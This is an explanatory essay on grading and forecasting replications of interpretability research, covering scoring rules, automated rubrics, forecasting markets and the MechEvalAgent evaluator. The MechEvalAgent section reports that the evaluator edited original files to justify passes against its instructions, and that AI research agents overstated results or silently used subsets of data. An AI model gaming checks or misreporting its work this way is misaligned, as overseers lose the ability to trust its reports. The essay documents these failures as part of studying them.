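A team can run the whole experiment in secret, then register a plan that fits the result. This is easier in interpretability than in psychology, where a trial requires recruiting participants, because a steering run may take an hour and leave no trace. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) discloses that its registrations are local files with time stamps and hashes (digital fingerprints), not entries in a third-party registry. A published hash can prove that a file hasn't changed, but neither a hash nor a time stamp can prove that the experiment came later.

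A partial solution is for someone outside the team to write the test prompts after the plan is public. The team then can't use secret runs to exploit chance quirks of those prompts. It can still learn from such runs roughly how large the effect will be, so it could choose S to get the grade it wants. The plan should therefore justify S by the claim or its intended use, and a reviewer should check the reasoning.

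A registration can also be too vague to constrain anyone. For example, "Steering will increase admissions of uncertainty" leaves open every choice in the table of grades above. Before registering, the team can ask two people to use the plan to grade a few invented results independently. If their grades differ, the plan needs more detail.

Even a precise plan doesn't ensure that a result will hold beyond the setup in which it was tested. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict its environment. A preregistered test with ample statistical power and controls for confounding found a large effect in one trained copy of the model. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed how they ran that copy or tested a different one.

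## Scoring rules for replications and for forecasts of them

A team that follows a registered plan gives each claim its own grade. Readers may also want a single number for the whole paper, and anyone who predicted the outcome may want to know how good the prediction was. "Scoring rule" can mean the formula for a replication score, which combines the results of many checks, or for a forecast score, which compares a probability stated before the experiment with the result.

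### Turning several grades into one score

To average the grades for a paper's claims, a grader first has to convert them to points. Here a full replication earns 1 point, a weaker replication 0.5, agreement in direction only 0.25, and a failure 0. The average excludes inconclusive claims, because an imprecise test isn't evidence against a claim.

| Claim | Grade | Points | Equal weight | Importance weight |
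|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the model's uncertainty | Full replication | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| The probe also works on new topics | Full replication | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Ablating the direction lowers admissions of uncertainty | Weaker replication | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| Steering along the direction raises admissions (central claim) | Failed replication | 0 | 25% | 60% |

The same four grades give three different scores:

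- Equal weights: (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625
- Importance weights: 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30
- Veto: the central claim failed, so the score is 0

With equal weights, the grader doesn't have to judge which claims matter, but the score depends on how finely the grader divided the paper. Listing the probe's success at five layers as five claims would have raised the equal-weight score to 6.5 ÷ 8, or 0.81, with little new evidence. Importance weights avoid this problem because the five layers would share the original 10%, but someone has to justify the 60% for steering. With these grades, the choice of weights can produce any score from 0 to 1, so the weights should be set in the registered plan.

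A veto makes sense when the other claims matter mainly because of the central one. A working probe is of little use to a developer who wants to control the model, but a researcher who wants to detect uncertainty would find it useful, and a score of 0 would hide that. A veto also makes the whole score depend on one test, so a bug in the steering code could reduce the paper's score to 0. A milder version caps the score, for instance at 0.25, when the central claim fails. If the result for the central claim is inconclusive, the grader should withhold the score, because there is no good reason to apply the veto or to waive it.

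The points are as arbitrary as the weights. If a weaker replication earned 0.8 instead of 0.5, the equal-weight score would rise from 0.625 to 0.70. Averaging also mixes different kinds of evidence, which Mechanistic Validity's tiers are meant to avoid, so a score should always appear next to the grades it averages.

### Five stars for psychology studies

Clearer Thinking uses equal weights in Transparent Replications, its project to repeat recent psychology studies. The score is the share of a study's main findings that replicated, converted to a scale of 0 to 5 stars:

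stars = 5 × (main findings that replicated ÷ main findings tested)

A study gets 2.5 stars if half its main findings replicate. Main findings are those that bear on the paper's primary hypotheses. A significant effect of income doesn't count, for example, if the researchers included income only as a control. A null result normally counts only if the original authors predicted it. A finding replicates if it has the same direction and meets a standard of statistical significance, usually the one the original paper used. The team lists the findings and the criteria in its preregistration.

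A star scale for interpretability would need a minimum effect size for each finding, because a replication can easily use many more prompts than the original study, enough for tiny effects to reach significance. Clearer Thinking sets no such minimum, reasoning that its samples are rarely much larger than the original ones, so tiny effects are unlikely to do so.

Transparent Replications' *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* gives an average replicability rating of 4.1 stars for the project's first 12 reports. Ten of the 12 replications (83%) confirmed all or most of the findings, while psychologists in a survey had expected 55%. If the true rate were 55%, ten or more successes out of 12 would occur about 4% of the time, so the psychologists were probably too pessimistic about studies like these.

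The star scale has two weaknesses. Many of the studies had a single main finding, so they could get only 0 or 5 stars. The scale also has no score for inconclusive results. The project attributes one of its two low scores to a lack of statistical power and doesn't regard it as meaningful evidence against the original paper.

Transparent Replications rates replicability, transparency and clarity separately. Transparency covers whether the data, code and materials are available and whether the researchers followed any preregistration. Clarity measures how likely a reader is to come away with an accurate impression of the study. The project introduced the clarity rating because a paper can claim more than its study showed, even if the study replicates. The study in its fifth report got 5 stars for replicability and 1 for clarity, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Similar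 differences are common in interpretability, where a measurement can replicate while its explanation remains doubtful.

### Replica's automatic rubrics

A rubric is a more detailed way to turn checks into a score. *Replica*, which Falck and colleagues released in August 2026, automatically generates one for each of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each task gives an AI agent a paper with one results figure removed. The agent has an hour and a share of one graphics processor to rerun the experiment, at a smaller scale if necessary, and redraw the figure.

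A language model writes the rubric without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric tests the paper's claims and not details such as the range of an axis. A second model then spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, results and working process. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
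- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions, so an agent with 0 for the claim and full marks on the other four would get 0.8. Falck and colleagues told their own agent that fabricated results would score zero, which amounts to a veto. The plain average wouldn't enforce one, because an agent with 0 for integrity and full marks elsewhere would also get 0.8.

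One of the published rubrics covers a figure about how language models learn facts. The original paper claims that overconfident errors emerge as a model acquires knowledge, that training on new facts quickly damages knowledge of old ones, and that mixing in old data partly prevents the damage. On the claim dimension, a replication scores about 0.5 if the damage appears but the old data makes no visible difference. It scores 1 if all three effects appear, or if most do and the agent clearly reports which one didn't. This is a reasonable way to train an agent, but the score is unsuitable as a grade for the paper because an honest replication can get a 1 even when one of the three claims failed. Falck and colleagues chose mostly well-regarded, highly cited papers and say that including a wider range of papers would require judges that can recognize when a result doesn't replicate.

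Automatic rubrics save a great deal of work. *PaperBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for AI agents that replicate AI research, developed each rubric with an author of the original paper, which took "many tens of hours of labor". A judge model then scored each of the rubric's smallest items as 0 or 1.

#### Agreement with human graders

To check Replica's rubrics, Falck and colleagues asked 19 experts to rank six attempts at the same figure from best to worst. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

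| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge with one fixed prompt and a human expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge's repeated scores agreed with each other much more than with people's scores, so its consistency doesn't show that its scores are right. The experts didn't agree closely with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the two automated judges disagreed, so agreement with experts may be higher on ordinary tasks. When the two judges ranked two attempts differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109).

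The rubric judge and the experts agreed more when the difference in scores was large. In a second test, the judge had scored one agent's attempt at least 0.2 points above both rivals, and experts ranked that attempt first in 71% of 41 rankings, compared with 33% expected by chance. Replica's scores seem good enough to separate a strong replication from a weak one, but a difference of a few hundredths means little.

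*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, found a similar gap between consistency and agreement. One judge model gave rubric items the same rating in all four runs 90% of the time, and the other did so 95% of the time. On scientific quality and impact, agreement with the experts was only 69%. The rubrics also missed the most criticisms on the papers that the experts commented on most.

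### The Brier score

Forecast scores answer a different question, namely how good someone's prediction was. A forecaster gives the probability p that a claim will replicate. Once the result is in, the outcome o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. One who always gives 50% scores 0.25 either way, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark for forecasts that contain no information.

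The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Average absolute error instead rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

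The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance do replicate. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out that a forecast of 30% for every study is perfectly calibrated if 30% replicate, but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will. That forecast would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, beating the 0.25 benchmark with no resolution. When the replication rate is far from 50%, a fairer benchmark is therefore the score from giving every claim the overall rate.

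### Automated forecasts in three rounds

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research, ran the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) to test whether software can usefully forecast replication results. It gave teams the results of hundreds of earlier replications to learn from. For each new claim, the teams received the text of the finding, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They had to return a probability that the claim would replicate.

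| Round | Claims scored | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Gap in replication rate between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 46% | 32 points |

In the first round, every team beat a set of random numbers, which is easy to do because random forecasts score about 0.33 on average. The Center for Open Science then released the outcomes for the teams to train on. In the second round, 78% of the claims in the highest-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the lowest-rated fifth. But the center said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research.

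The last round drew its claims from a different project, on health behavior. Teams forecast 46 claims, but only 41 had completed replications. The forecasts still separated the claims fairly well, as 61% of the highest-rated fifth replicated and 29% of the lowest. Calibration was worse, and the claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, and warns that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions.

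The count of eight successful teams is particularly weak evidence. A team that flipped a coin to forecast either 60% or 40% for each claim would beat 0.25 on 41 claims about 27% of the time. The center's comparison uses each team's best set of forecasts, and in the first round teams could submit three. The best of three independent coin-flip sets would beat 0.25 about 60% of the time. On 130 claims, the best of three would beat it only about a third of the time, so luck can't plausibly explain why all 15 teams succeeded in the second round.

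### People forecasting 28 classic studies

Chandrashekar and colleagues asked people to forecast 28 replications of well-known psychology experiments. The forecasters could read the original articles and the replication plans. They first estimated the probability that each study would replicate in a survey, then traded in a prediction market. Each trader started with points worth $50 and bought or sold contracts that paid out only if a given study replicated. The price can be read as the group's probability of success, since traders who think it's too low have a reason to buy.

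| | Prediction market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (57% actually replicated) | 70% | 65% |
| Studies on the correct side of 50% | 18 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Both methods were too optimistic on average, although with only 28 studies the gaps could be due to chance. Getting 18 right is only slightly better than the 16 from predicting that every study would replicate. The survey's Brier score was barely better than the 0.245 from giving every study a 57% chance, which was the actual replication rate, although nobody knew that rate beforehand.

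The market had a smaller absolute error than the survey (0.40 against 0.46), but Chandrashekar and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence because the p-value of 0.011 was above their 0.005 significance cutoff. They found no evidence of a difference in Brier scores. Market prices ranged more widely (35% to 95%) than survey averages (45% to 82%), and absolute error rewards more extreme forecasts, so the Brier score is the fairer comparison. The Brier results give little reason to pay for a market when a survey is available.

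In earlier projects, checking whether the original p-value was below 0.005 predicted replication almost as well as prediction markets did. Gordon and colleagues, whose pooled data Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, found a correlation with outcomes of 0.46 for this check and 0.58 for market prices. Findings below the cutoff replicated 74% of the time, and significant findings above it 28% of the time. The check probably wouldn't work well for interpretability, where a large set of prompts can make the p-value for a trivial effect extremely small. The ratio of the original effect to the effects of random vectors might be a better predictor.

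### Forecasting ordered grades

The Brier score suits outcomes with two possible values. Grades have an order, and a forecaster who expects a weaker replication is closer to the truth than one who expects a failure if the result turns out to be a full replication. The ranked probability score takes that into account. It adds up the forecast probabilities from the lowest grade upward and compares the running totals with those of the actual result:

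RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²] ÷ (k − 1)

Here k is the number of grades and Fᵢ is the forecast probability that the result will get grade i or lower. Oᵢ is 1 if the result got grade i or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and with two grades the formula gives the Brier score.

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 30% chance of failing, a 50% chance of replicating partially (here meaning more weakly) and a 20% chance of replicating fully. The running totals are 0.30 and 0.80.

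| Result | O₁ and O₂ | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 and 1 | (0.7² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 | 0.265 |
| Partial | 0 and 1 | (0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 2 | 0.065 |
| Full | 0 and 0 | (0.3² + 0.8²) ÷ 2 | 0.365 |

Two forecasters might both give full replication a 20% chance, with one putting the remaining 80% on partial replication and the other putting it on failure. If the claim replicates fully, the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.64. A version of the Brier score that ignored the order of the grades would score them equally.

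"Inconclusive" doesn't belong on this scale, because an imprecise test isn't a step between failure and success. The simplest solution is to cancel the forecast if the result is inconclusive. Forecasters can also give a separate probability of an inconclusive result.

### What a forecast adds to a grade

A grade records what the replication found but not how much the result should surprise readers. If forecasters gave a steering claim a 90% chance of replicating and it failed, their Brier score would be 0.81, and researchers who had built on the claim would need to reconsider. If the forecasters had given it 20%, their score would be 0.04, and the failure would mostly confirm what people already believed. Without a dated forecast, people can easily say afterward that everybody expected the result.

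*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) lists several uses, including this one and choosing the sample size. In the steering example, the original effect was 0.30. If forecasters expect 0.12, the replication needs about (0.30 ÷ 0.12)² = 6.25 times as many independent prompts for the same power. Forecasts can also help decide what to replicate, which *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) names as one of several uses for such methods, since replications are slow and costly. A claim that forecasters give about a 50% chance of replicating is usually a better target than an equally important one at 95%, because the result will resolve more uncertainty.

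A forecast shouldn't change the grade, because the grade depends on the new data and the forecast records what people believed about the claim. Chandrashekar and colleagues likewise conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its result.

Forecasters also need to be independent of the experiment. Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded members of the replication team from forecasting. Independence is harder to enforce in interpretability, because a forecaster could secretly run the experiment first, just as a team could before registering its plan. Organizers could ask forecasters to declare any trial runs and score the forecasts of those who did them separately.

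### Forecasts that nobody can settle

Organizers can score a forecast only if everyone can agree on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a steering result "will replicate", and the effect is 0.12 in the replication instead of the original 0.30. The forecast's Brier score is 0.04 if the judge counts that as a success and 0.64 if the judge counts it as a failure, so the forecaster has to predict the judge's decision as well as the experimental result.

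Small gaps in a definition can also change a grade or the score of a forecast. Under the registered steering plan, the grade was "full replication" with a two-sided test of the difference in size but would have been "weaker replication" with a one-sided test. A forecast of 10% for failure, 20% for direction-only agreement, 40% for a weaker replication and 30% for a full one has a ranked probability score of 0.20 with the two-sided test and 0.06 with the one-sided test. A bet that at least 10 of Hong's 11 checks on emotion vectors would pass could have been won or lost depending on whether a correlation with the wrong sign counted as a pass.

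Manifold's play-money market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* has no clear rule for resolving. The problem counts as solved when researchers generally accept that they understand most of the model's internal computations well enough to explain and predict its behavior. The criteria include no list of computations to check and no rule for deciding when researchers agree. The market is due to close in 2055, and its 33% estimate can't be scored until someone judges whether they do.

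A forecasting question is easier to settle when its outcome can be counted, but the rule has to count the outcome named in the question. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) used a public list of research problems that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had proposed. The market settled at 14%, but its rule counted problems "listed as having existing work", which may not have been solved. Traders who went by the title were therefore forecasting a different quantity from those who went by the rule.

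A forecasting question about a replication should specify the claim, the exact model, the smallest effect of interest and the rule that assigns the grade. It should also specify a deadline, who will settle the question, and what happens if nobody finishes the test, as with the five claims missing from the last round of the Center for Open Science's challenge. A good preregistration already contains most of this.

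### Forecasts of interpretability replications

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published forecasts of whether specific interpretability results would replicate. The markets above are about progress in the field. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes markets for choosing research projects, but their outcomes include whether a blog post gets 50 upvotes and whether a leading conference accepts the paper, both of which can happen even if the result doesn't replicate.

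*Predictive Credit* (2026) surveys work on forecasting the outcomes of AI experiments in general. Its own method measures how much a research agent's explanation improves forecasts of numerical changes in an experiment. Interpretability researchers could adapt this method to claims that are hard to grade directly. If an account of a circuit is right, people who have read it should forecast the effects of new interventions better than people who have read a rival account.

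A survey would be an easy way to start. Before running the registered steering test, the team could send the plan to 20 researchers and ask each for a probability for every grade. One replication would be weak evidence of who forecasts well, since a single score is mostly luck. Even the 28 psychology studies gave only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43 at the usual 5% level. Interpretability papers often contain several claims, so scored forecasts would accumulate faster, but forecasts for claims about the same model and vector would tend to be right or wrong together.

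## Who checks the verdict: authors, independent teams and AI graders

The team that runs a replication usually grades it too. It knows the experiment better than anyone, but it can't easily see its own mistakes, and after weeks of work it may prefer one grade to another. Outsiders can help by reviewing the plan before the experiment, auditing the code afterward, and checking the grade.

### What an outsider can catch

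The original authors are often the best reviewers of a plan because they know details the paper left out. If a steering paper omits which layer to use, an email to the authors may save the replicators a search over 40 settings and keep them from reporting a false null. But authors also have a stake in the outcome and may argue for setting the smallest effect of interest low, so someone who doubts the finding should also review the plan.

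People mostly look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so it is useful to have an outsider audit the code. An auditor who sees the code but not the results has no reason to search harder after a failure than after a success. The auditor can also run the code on artificial activations that contain an effect of known size and check whether it reports that size.

Rerunning an experiment won't reveal an error in the choice of measurement. In an invented example by Lan and colleagues, a paper uses activation patching to find the components that let a medical model flag possible heart attacks. Auditors repeat the main experiments with new seeds and equivalent prompts and get similar effects. They then notice that the paper measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several components have almost no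 effect, or a negative one. A replicator who copied the paper's metric would have graded those components' effects as full replications, which would be correct for the claim about probability but not for the claim that the components drive the decision.

A second person can check the grade by applying the registered rules to the results without seeing the first grade. This might have caught Hong's emotion-vector correlation, which counted as a pass despite having the wrong sign.

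### Measuring agreement between graders

The share of claims on which two graders agree is a poor measure of their reliability. Some agreement arises by chance, and a disagreement between "failed" and "full" is worse than one between "weaker" and "full". *Weighted kappa* accounts for both:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A disagreement counts more the further apart the two grades are. With three grades (failed, weaker and full), a disagreement between neighboring grades counts 0.5, and one between "failed" and "full" counts 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

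Suppose two graders assess the same 30 claims, and each gives every grade ten times:

| | B: failed | B: weaker | B: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: failed | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A: weaker | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A: full | 0 | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 22 claims, or 73%. All eight disagreements are between neighboring grades, so the observed disagreement is 8 × 0.5 = 4. If the graders had assigned their grades at random, each cell would contain 10 × 10 ÷ 30 = 3.33 claims on average. Four cells are one step from agreement and two cells are two steps away, so the expected disagreement is:

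4 × 3.33 × 0.5 + 2 × 3.33 × 1 = 13.3

Kappa is therefore 1 − 4 ÷ 13.3 = 0.70. If all eight disagreements had been between "failed" and "full", the graders would still have agreed on 73% of the claims, but kappa would have been 0.40. Ordinary kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, is 0.60 in both cases.

Graders should fix the weights in advance because the choice affects the result. Squaring the distances, a common alternative, changes the two values to 0.80 and 0.20. "Inconclusive" doesn't fit on the scale, so graders should report separately how often they agree that a result is inconclusive. Thirty claims give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.9 around the 0.70. Few papers have that many claims, so graders usually have to combine several replications to get a useful kappa.

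### Second Look Research

The group Second Look Research replicates AI safety work, including interpretability. It began with an online post in which its founder complained that several well-received safety papers were hard to replicate. The founder estimated that a junior researcher could find out how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours, and several readers offered to fund a pilot. Another reader, who had tried to build on a published paper, replied that checking it had taken far longer.

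The founder set out the group's approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. It gives five criteria for choosing a paper:

- **Narrative influence:** how much the paper shapes discussion of AI safety, policy or the practices of AI companies
- **Research dependence:** whether other important research relies on it
- **Vulnerability:** whether it seems unlikely to replicate or generalize
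- **Difficulty:** how much time and money a replication would take
- **Recency:** whether a replication could appear within a few weeks of the paper

The team plans to implement each paper from scratch, exactly as written, even if the authors have released their code. It then looks for weaknesses, such as a badly implemented baseline, an effect limited to one family of models, or a limitation that is visible in the code but missing from the paper. If the team can't reproduce the result, it asks the authors for help. If they still disagree, the team attaches the authors' comment to the published replication.

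Rewriting the code from the paper's text tests whether the paper describes the experiment well enough to repeat. If the results don't match the original, the cause could be the description, the original code or the new code. Second Look's first replicators found that some released code was incomplete or used different parameters from the paper. Running both the original and new code helps locate the cause.

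The first replicators worked through a summer fellowship in 2026. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists it as one of two programs at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory that summer. Some of the work tested older findings on newer models. One such test found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This was a generalization test by the definitions used here.

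Second Look doesn't appear to use a fixed set of grades. The founder expects most replications to report that everything works, with at most two very minor issues. For an unexplained failure, the founder suggests listing what the team tried and admitting that nobody knows why it didn't work. It would help readers if Second Look also said whether such a result was a failed replication or an inconclusive one, which depends on whether the test was precise and its positive control worked.

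#### Bad papers and haunted houses

The founder thinks that influential papers that are plainly wrong are rare, and that most papers' claims are true in some sense but incomplete. The founder compares looking for "bad" papers to sending a team to find haunted houses, because the team will return with convincing stories even though ghosts aren't real. Replicators should therefore try to tell the full story instead of trying to expose anyone.

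The warning about bias is sound, because a team that keeps checking a paper it distrusts will eventually find something that fails by chance. But comparing false findings to ghosts assumes there are none to find, and some published findings are false. In the social sciences, Tyner and colleagues found that nearly half of 274 claims failed their main criterion for replication. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for interpretability.

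Second Look's own results couldn't settle the question either, because its vulnerability criterion favors papers that seem unlikely to replicate. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but failures would probably be more common among these papers than in the field as a whole. The founder is considering letting the community vote on which papers to replicate, to reduce selection bias. Voters would still favor famous or controversial papers, though, and only a random sample would give a fair estimate.

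#### Are replications neglected?

Some commenters on the founder's post doubted that the work is needed. One agreed that some papers don't tell the full story but was not convinced that replications lack incentives or that publishing more of them would improve research much. This commenter asked for a recent example in which an early replication would have saved other researchers significant effort. The founder named an adversarial training paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The paper's authors later acknowledged that parts of their original write-up were misleading. Because they corrected the record themselves, the example is weak support for outside replication.

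Wang and colleagues published their indirect-object circuit in 2022, but it wasn't clear that its score depends on the ablation method until Miller and colleagues' work in 2024. An earlier check could have warned people who were comparing scores across papers, though nobody has estimated how much work it would have saved.

Another objection was that AI companies must already replicate the techniques they adopt. The founder doubts that this happens much and says the results would not be public if it did. This reply is persuasive for interpretability, where many findings explain a model without leading to a technique a company would use. Commenters also suggested that a finding attracts scrutiny once it becomes important enough, but the founder answers that by then other research will already depend on it.

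### Continuous reviewing

Replicators have few places to publish. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has invited reports on published papers from across machine learning, and Lan and colleagues mention outlets that collect reproductions or negative results. No journal or conference appears to have a track specifically for replications of interpretability work. Many useful checks therefore appear only in forum comments or social media threads, where people who read only the paper won't see them. In one comment that Lan and colleagues cite, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a different method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

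Lan and colleagues propose to collect such findings on a shared platform where researchers can review a result at any time after its publication. They call this *continuous reviewing* and intend it to complement peer review. (They use "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions, so their terms differ from those used here.)

The platform would host repositories of experiments, including partial and negative results too small for a paper. Other users could comment on a single plot, continue an abandoned experiment or post a failed rerun. It would record who contributed what, so checking other people's work could count toward a career. Readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts, who could remain anonymous to the public.

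The platform would also host guidelines that anyone could propose and the community could revise. A page might recommend a control for circuit studies and link to experiments that support or undermine that advice. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, but they warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

#### Tracking which claims depend on which

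The most original part of the proposal is a graph that links each claim to the evidence, assumptions and other claims behind it. A citation usually points to a whole paper, but a link in the graph could point to a single plot. If a replication undermined that plot, the system would lower its estimate of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Software would suggest the estimates for people to accept or reject.

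Suppose one paper claims that a probe reads a model's uncertainty, and a second paper steers the model along the probe's direction. If the probe fails to replicate, it would help to alert the second paper's readers, but automatically downgrading the steering claim would be a mistake because the steering effect may have been measured independently of the probe's accuracy. For example, Jacopin's steering result held after he corrected the activation readings that accompanied it. The graph would need to distinguish claims that a finding only inspired from claims that can't be true without it.

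#### Objections and replies

Lan and colleagues answer five objections. Their strongest reply is to the view that practical success is enough. They reply that someone still has to define success, since a steering method may "work" on one benchmark and fail in real use. The earlier examples support this, because a steered model can produce the intended word without behaving as claimed.

They answer the fear that standards would restrict research by saying that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should remove arbitrary ones. They give a similar answer to the objection that terms such as "steering well" are hard to define. Guidelines could require representative tests without imposing one threshold everywhere, and a study that can't meet a requirement could be marked as uncertain. Both answers depend on the community's restraint, which they can't guarantee.

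The remaining objections are that the field is too young for standards and that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues argue that starting slowly now is better than trying to organize a much larger literature later, and that general methods such as patching and steering are likely to last. They seem right about the methods, since patching raises many of the same questions about controls and metrics in a 2026 model as in a 2022 circuit.

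The biggest obstacle is participation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform depends on active users and has none yet. They hope to test interest through surveys and workshops. A replication platform could also attract many easy criticisms of famous papers but few careful reruns, because writing a comment takes much less work than running an experiment.

### MechEvalAgent

AI agents could supply some of that missing labor. *The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent in February 2026, a system built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It checks an interpretability study by running its code as well as reading its report. Separate agents work through yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

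- **Coherence:** Do the conclusions match the results, and did the researchers follow their plan?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the same results?
- **Generalizability:** Does the finding hold for a new model or new data? The agent gets up to three tries to find a suitable one.

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results. If the original researcher was also an AI agent, it may still share blind spots with the agent that repeats the experiment.

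The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known result, and in another ten, an AI agent had investigated an open question. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, with one author assigned to each study.

#### What it found

Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human judges was above 80% on all three subjects. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that people identified and reported 51 others. The humans averaged 2.2 hours per study, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-written studies and about an hour for human-written ones.

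The system's best catches came from comparing a claim with the code or output. One AI-written study said that its results "strongly supported" a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favored the wrong answer. In another, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The system also found that a human-written repository was missing the code for two of the paper's experiments.

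It also explained why the circuit score described earlier rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on a rerun. The original AI agent had calculated the score from only the first 20 examples without saying so, whereas MechEvalAgent used the full dataset. The human judge had noticed nothing wrong. The higher score on the full dataset gives no reason to downgrade the circuit.

People were better at noticing when a correct number was described wrongly. One study reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it covered the whole task, but a human judge noticed that it came from translation alone.

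#### How much to trust the agreement

The 80% agreement figure doesn't correct for chance. On average, 27% of the consistency checks failed. If the agent and the humans had each failed 27% of checks at random, they would have agreed about 60% of the time. Agreement of 80% would then correspond to an ordinary kappa of about 0.5, which is respectable but much less impressive than 80% sounds. Only one person judged each study, so it is also unknown how often two humans would have agreed.

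The comparison of failures favors the system as well. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each study, and a check counted as failed if any run failed it, while each human had one attempt. People rated the system's output above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they rated only one of its three runs, so they may never have checked some of the 51 additional issues. Others reflect different readings of the checklist. For instance, the system marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when people did not, sometimes even after stating that the new block fixed an earlier error.

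More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure. A single code error counted as a failure, and AI agents often fixed such errors in the next step, so this percentage isn't the share of findings that failed to replicate.

To test whether running the code mattered, the researchers built two weaker versions of the evaluator. One could read only the final report, and the other could read all the files but run nothing. Their agreement with people fell to about 45% on average, which is worse than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions, partly because both marked too many checks as failed. An evaluator that could answer "can't tell" might have done much better. The result therefore shows that a reviewer who can't run the code shouldn't be forced to give a verdict, not that reading code is useless. This is another reason to include "inconclusive" among the grades.

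The evaluator itself needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the original files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its file access and used version control to detect changes. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Anyone using such a system to check a replication should keep an untouched copy of the code and have a person inspect any failure that would change the grade.

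### Published explanations as an answer key

Another way to test an AI system is to see whether it reaches the conclusions in published papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this for circuits and found that the published conclusions were an unreliable answer key.

In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of six known circuits and asked to work out what each component does. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention and write its own test prompts. It then grouped components that seemed to have the same function. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human ones. The agent often came close, but it did no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

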